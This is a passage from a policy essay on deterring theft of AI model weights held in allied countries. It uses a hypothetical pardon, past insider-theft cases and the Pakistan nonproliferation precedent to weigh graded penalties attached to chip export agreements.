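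The Security Council would be unlikely to pass such a rule soon, since China could veto it and is the destination in most of the known chip cases. Washington would also have trouble demanding it. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 expressly rules out mandatory licensing for developing or distributing AI models (National Law Review, *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, 2026). A memo reported the same month told agencies to guard leading models and data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). Security standards do not require a licensing system, but partners would still ask why their rules should be binding when Washington's framework is voluntary. An agreement attached to each partner's chip purchases is more realistic.

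### A hypothetical pardon

Suppose an American company stores its best model in a data centre in an allied country whose military bases the United States needs. An engineer there, a local citizen, copies the weights and sells them to a firm in a rival state. The company discovers the copying two months later. The engineer is popular at home because he helped build the national AI industry, and he hints that a minister knew. He apologises on television, and the ally's president pardons him the next day.

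The delay is realistic. According to CBS News' *Former Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese firms*, Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files between May 2022 and April 2023. Google found the uploads only after learning that he had presented himself as the chief executive of another company at an investor conference in Beijing. A judge has since overturned part of his conviction, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

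An investigation can also fail because the suspect leaves the country. In October 2026, American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recording device. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they kept the case sealed until his arrest because they feared he would flee. OpenAI says no weights were lost in the incident, nobody alleges that a foreign government directed him, and he is presumed innocent. If a suspect in such a case had already left, American investigators would have depended on the government of the country he reached.

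If the United States treated the ally as it treated Pakistan, the State Department would call the pardon an internal matter and ask the ally to share its findings. The ally would send summaries and later accept written questions. The United States would make no finding about the minister. Five years later, it would freeze the assets of the engineer and his broker, and Congress would attach a condition to aid, which the president would waive for reasons kept secret.

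The United States keeps its bases, and the ally continues to pass on some information. But nobody outside the ally's government learns whether the engineer sold a second copy. That information may also arrive too late. Khan's customers needed years to build a plant, while a rival with enough servers could use the weights within days.

**Handled under terms agreed beforehand.** In this version, the ally accepted four conditions when it bought its chips. The terms are illustrative and rest on inference from Pakistan's case. American investigators may question any suspect within 14 days, with the ally's officials present, about who received the weights and how many copies exist. A joint panel publishes its conclusions within 90 days. Penalties depend on what it finds:

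| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The ally took reasonable care and produced the suspect | No penalty; help with security |
| The ally was careless but produced the suspect | Stricter conditions on new chip licences |
| The ally withheld the suspect or evidence | No licences for the most advanced chips until it cooperates |
| Officials ordered or knowingly allowed the theft | Chip exports and arms sales stop |

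The president may waive a penalty for six months but must publish the reason and what the United States received in return. The ally can still pardon the engineer, because the agreement covers his information, not his punishment. A pardon might even help by removing his fear of prosecution at home.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, has a comparable structure for a much more ambitious ban. Its members would have to assist, or at least not impede, one another's reasonable measures, and they would use dispute resolution to avoid unnecessary "Protective Actions".

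### What each choice would cost

Access is the most valuable term and the hardest to obtain. The engineer would probably talk only if American prosecutors promised not to use his answers against him, so the United States might have to give up trying him. He might also protect the minister if his own government's officials were in the room. Allies would demand the same access in return, and Washington would then have to let them question American suspects when an American company leaked a partner's technology. Some allies would refuse and buy fewer American chips, or switch to Chinese ones as those improve.

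Publishing a finding makes it harder to pretend that nothing happened, but it can reveal investigators' sources and methods. Governments must also be willing to reach a finding. New Paradigms Forum's *Learning from the NPT Regime's Challenges* describes how hard it has been to gather enough votes at the IAEA to find Iran in violation, even when the agency's own reports documented repeated breaches. A joint panel could deadlock for the same reason. And if no penalty follows a published finding, other governments learn that the violation went unpunished, whereas silence might have left them unsure.

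Graded penalties avoid the choice Bush faced between a severe finding against Pakistan and no finding at all. They would still fall on innocent local companies, and officials would argue over what counted as reasonable care. The scale also has to reward good conduct. The Center for a New American Security (2019) argued that sanctions stay effective only if countries benefit from restraint. Singapore was not exempted from the five-country rule despite its prosecutions.

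Requiring the president to explain a waiver reduces his flexibility. If he wrote that he had spared the ally to keep access to its bases, the ally's opposition would use the statement against its government, which might offer less in future. He might also simply repeat the wording of the law, as Hillary Clinton's 2011 certification did. Requiring him to name what the United States had received would make that harder, though some of the benefits would be secret.

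The most serious drawback of penalising partners is that they may stop reporting leaks. If an allied police force discovers the theft first, its government has a reason to say nothing, and so does a data centre company that fears losing its licences. Lighter penalties for prompt reporting and much heavier ones for concealment would help, but only if hidden leaks often come to light. Stolen weights may leave no trace outside the company's own computers, and a government confident that nobody will find out has little to gain from a lighter penalty.
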